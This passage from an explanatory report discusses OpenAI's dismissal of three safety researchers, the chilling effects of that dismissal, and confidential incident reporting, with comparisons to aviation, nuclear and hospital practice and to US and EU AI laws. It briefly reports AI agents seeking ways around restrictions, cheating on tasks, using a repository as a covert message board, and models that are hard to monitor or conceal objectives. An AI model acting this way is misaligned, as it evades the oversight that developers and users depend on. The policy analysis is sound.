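OpenAI accuses the three researchers of mishandling confidential material. Its spokesperson told CBS News that they had acted "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust the work requires (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared the material with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI later added that the dismissals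 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company has not published its evidence.

The researchers deny the charge. Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations one by one in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter dated a week after the dismissals became public.

| Researcher | The conduct in question | The researcher's answer |
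| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they stood while the company was still writing them |
| Balesni | Sharing material in work with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor | Senior staff supported the work, and he removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | Reading an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, asked for the access to end, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident |

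All three also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They argue that the article undermined their work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was given the reason for his firing verbally, not in writing.

According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Someone leaking secrets would use that setting, but so would a careful person discussing security problems, so outsiders can't tell from this whether the researchers broke a rule. The fact that the three worked on safety doesn't settle the matter either, because a developer has legitimate secrets and details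 of an unresolved security flaw could help attackers.

The researchers say that their abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The dismissed researchers had no clear warning of which rules they might break, and people who are unsure what the rules forbid tend to say less than the rules allow. Riley notes that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he was dismissed for sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

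A small drop in each person's willingness to speak could make a secret much less likely to come out. If the dismissals halved each person's 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that a secret known to 50 people comes out would fall from 40% to 22%. In the Larkfield example, where concealment was cheaper if the chance of exposure was below one in three, that drop would lead the managers to conceal instead of disclose.

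Nobody has independently measured whether the dismissals had a chilling effect at OpenAI. The researchers mention that 394 employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so many of them evidently felt free to take a public position before October. Nobody has published a survey from afterward, and outsiders wouldn't notice if employees had stopped raising concerns. OpenAI kept publishing reports of its agents misbehaving, but managers approved those disclosures. The dismissals also drew attention, including the letter from Congress, which contained 11 sets of questions and requested a promise not to fire people who share safety information. A company that expects this kind of reaction has a reason to hesitate before dismissing a safety researcher.

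A designated contact like Korbak is in a weak position. If METR had learned something that OpenAI's managers didn't expect it to know, the managers would have suspected him first, whoever had told METR. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, an insider is safer when the accused can't trace a response to one person. OpenAI could provide some of that cover by letting outside investigators talk to any employee without a manager present. The researchers asked for something close to this in their letter, when they urged OpenAI to honor Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

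### Reporting problems without starting a run

Other industries have found ways to learn about dangerous mistakes without announcing each one to the public.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

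Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. NASA removes details that could identify people and airlines, warns the industry about urgent dangers and puts many of the reports in a public database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the aviation regulator waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

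Such a scheme lowers the danger of a run because customers read about a mistake without knowing whose it was. It would be harder to set up for AI. A report about a pilot who misheard an altitude could come from any of thousands of flights, but there may be only one developer whose agents used an internal software repository as a message board. Removing names would not hide the company, and colleagues could probably guess who had reported it. Pilots also mainly fear the regulator, which can promise to be lenient, but that promise wouldn't bind the employer, whom an AI researcher fears.

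The American nuclear industry relies on private inspections by peers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO gives the results to the company's leaders and does not publish them. Chief executives hear each other's grades at a closed meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium, so a company can face consequences for a badly run plant without its customers learning of the grade.

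This arrangement failed seriously at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant in private for years, but its managers did not change enough. In 1987 the government regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the company's board, and top executives left. Private inspection worked better once a public regulator had shown that it was willing to close a plant.

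Nuclear companies had good reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them, and they mostly sold electricity in separate regions. AI developers also share a reputation, but they compete for the same customers. A developer would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect its newest model because the rival might use what it learned.

In 2001, hospitals at the University of Michigan began telling patients about harmful mistakes, apologizing and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the full program began.

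| Per 100,000 patient visits and stays | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New claims per month | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The time to settle a typical claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospitals' liability costs fell by more than half. The study by Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period, so the program may have caused only part of the improvement. A later study of Massachusetts hospitals, which included comparison hospitals, found smaller and more mixed improvements, but little evidence that admitting mistakes leads to a flood of claims.

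The hospital told the injured patient without telling every other patient. Larkfield could do the same by writing privately to the customers whose files leaked, so that they can change their passwords. Each would learn what they need to know without learning that all the other customers are wondering whether to leave. This works with 20 customers, but a letter to 20,000 would probably reach a newspaper the same day. It also doesn't help when the potential victims can't be identified, as with a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

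An independent investigation can help a developer after an allegation, because people are more likely to believe an outsider than the company itself. But an investigation can take weeks, while trust can collapse in days. ABC News reports that METR published its detailed findings on the Hugging Face breach in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted its part. The worst of the run on Silicon Valley Bank took a day, and the 2023 revolt by OpenAI's staff was over in four days. An investigation that begins after the allegation will therefore be too late to stop a run, though it may still influence a customer whose contract comes up for renewal later.

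Investigators who have access before anything goes wrong would know the systems, so they could tell customers within a day or two whether an allegation fits what they have seen. But if the allegation is true, their findings could also start a run. The developer may also limit what they can see, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

| Arrangement | Danger of a run | Reason to conceal | Main difficulty for AI |
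| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential reports to a neutral body | Low, since the public sees only anonymous lessons | Lower for staff, because reporting is safer | With few developers, the details can reveal the source |
| Private inspection by peers | Low unless the results leak | Lower, because inspectors look for themselves | The inspectors work for competitors |
| Admission with compensation | Low if few people are affected | Lower if paying early is cheaper than a lawsuit | Some dangers have no identifiable victim |
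| Independent investigation | Lower if the findings are reassuring, higher if they are damning | Lower only if the access is broad | The developer often sets the scope, and the work takes weeks |

### What the law requires of AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to officials, but none of these laws requires developers to tell the public at the same time.

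| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | An anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report by the office |

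SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives its two deadlines, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first summary of reported incidents. Until then, outsiders can't learn how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from requests under the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may black out whatever they call a trade secret. Officials may also share the reports with the federal government, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

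The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because a 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to an incident that falls outside the definition. California's list of critical incidents mostly covers large-scale harm that has already happened and cases in which somebody died or was injured. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that increases the risk of a catastrophe. As far as is known, the breach of the Medicare portal injured nobody. The agents on the German wiki did look for ways around OpenAI's restrictions, but the company could argue that cheating on tasks didn't increase the risk of a catastrophe.

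SB 53 also protects some employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that a developer may not use any rule or contract to stop them from disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. An agreement like the one under which departing OpenAI staff could have lost their shares in 2024 could no longer lawfully block such a report.

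SB 53's protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a programmer who comes across a leak may not qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a catastrophic risk must involve at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and that companies that evaluate models get no protection. The list of people an employee may report to does not include journalists or outside safety groups. An OpenAI researcher who told METR about a hidden danger without permission would therefore get little help from this law, while one who told the attorney general might have a strong case.

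Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights at work. Posting those rights could help at little cost, because an engineer who doesn't know about the attorney general's office may think they can only report a concern to a manager or a newspaper.

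New York's RAISE Act has the shortest general deadline, 72 hours, but its final version has no whistleblower rules of its own. Employees there rely on the state's general labor law, which protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body.

European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, as U4 notes, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and if someone contests a dismissal, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. In some cases people can also go to the press and keep their protection, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. It is unclear how much this would help someone who works for an American developer in San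 Francisco.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would forbid retaliation against people who report AI security flaws or violations and let them claim their jobs back. After Jacob Coxon's posts in September 2026, three senators with very different views of AI backed the same AI safety bill, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

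### Does confidentiality protect companies that deserve to lose customers?

The main objection to confidential reporting is that some developers ought to lose customers. If Larkfield was careless with people's files, its customers have good reason to leave, but they won't learn this from a confidential report. Larkfield then keeps revenue that would have gone to a more careful rival, which gives developers less reason to be careful.

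Supporters of confidentiality reply that without it, people often stay silent. Suppose developers have 100 serious faults a year. If every report became public, managers and staff might report only 20, and public pressure might get all 20 fixed. If reports stayed confidential, people might report 80, and more faults would be fixed as long as the regulator could get more than a quarter of those repaired. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI. The volume of aviation reports suggests that people will admit a great deal when it is safe, though it can't show how much they would have admitted anyway.

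This reply depends on a regulator that can force repairs. NASA can't order airlines to fix a plane, but the aviation regulator can. At Peach Bottom, private criticism achieved little until the government closed the plant. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but can't order a developer to withdraw a model. A developer that reports a fault and then does nothing may never hear from the office again.

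Confidentiality can also protect the person who made the report without protecting the company. A regulator could publish that Larkfield leaked files and withhold everything about how it found out. Customers could then decide whether to keep using Larkfield, but the source is hard to hide when only three people knew about the leak. Regular inspections make it easier to protect the source, since the regulator could have found the problem itself.

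Publishing later is another compromise. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly give the maker about 90 days to repair it before they announce it. If Larkfield had the same period, its customers would learn about the leak and the repair together and would have less reason to leave suddenly. The affected customers would still need a private warning at once, because someone could use their stolen passwords during those 90 days. A delay also helps little when nobody knows how to repair the fault. If the model sometimes conceals its objectives, for example, customers will get the same bad news three months later, after relying on the model in the meantime.
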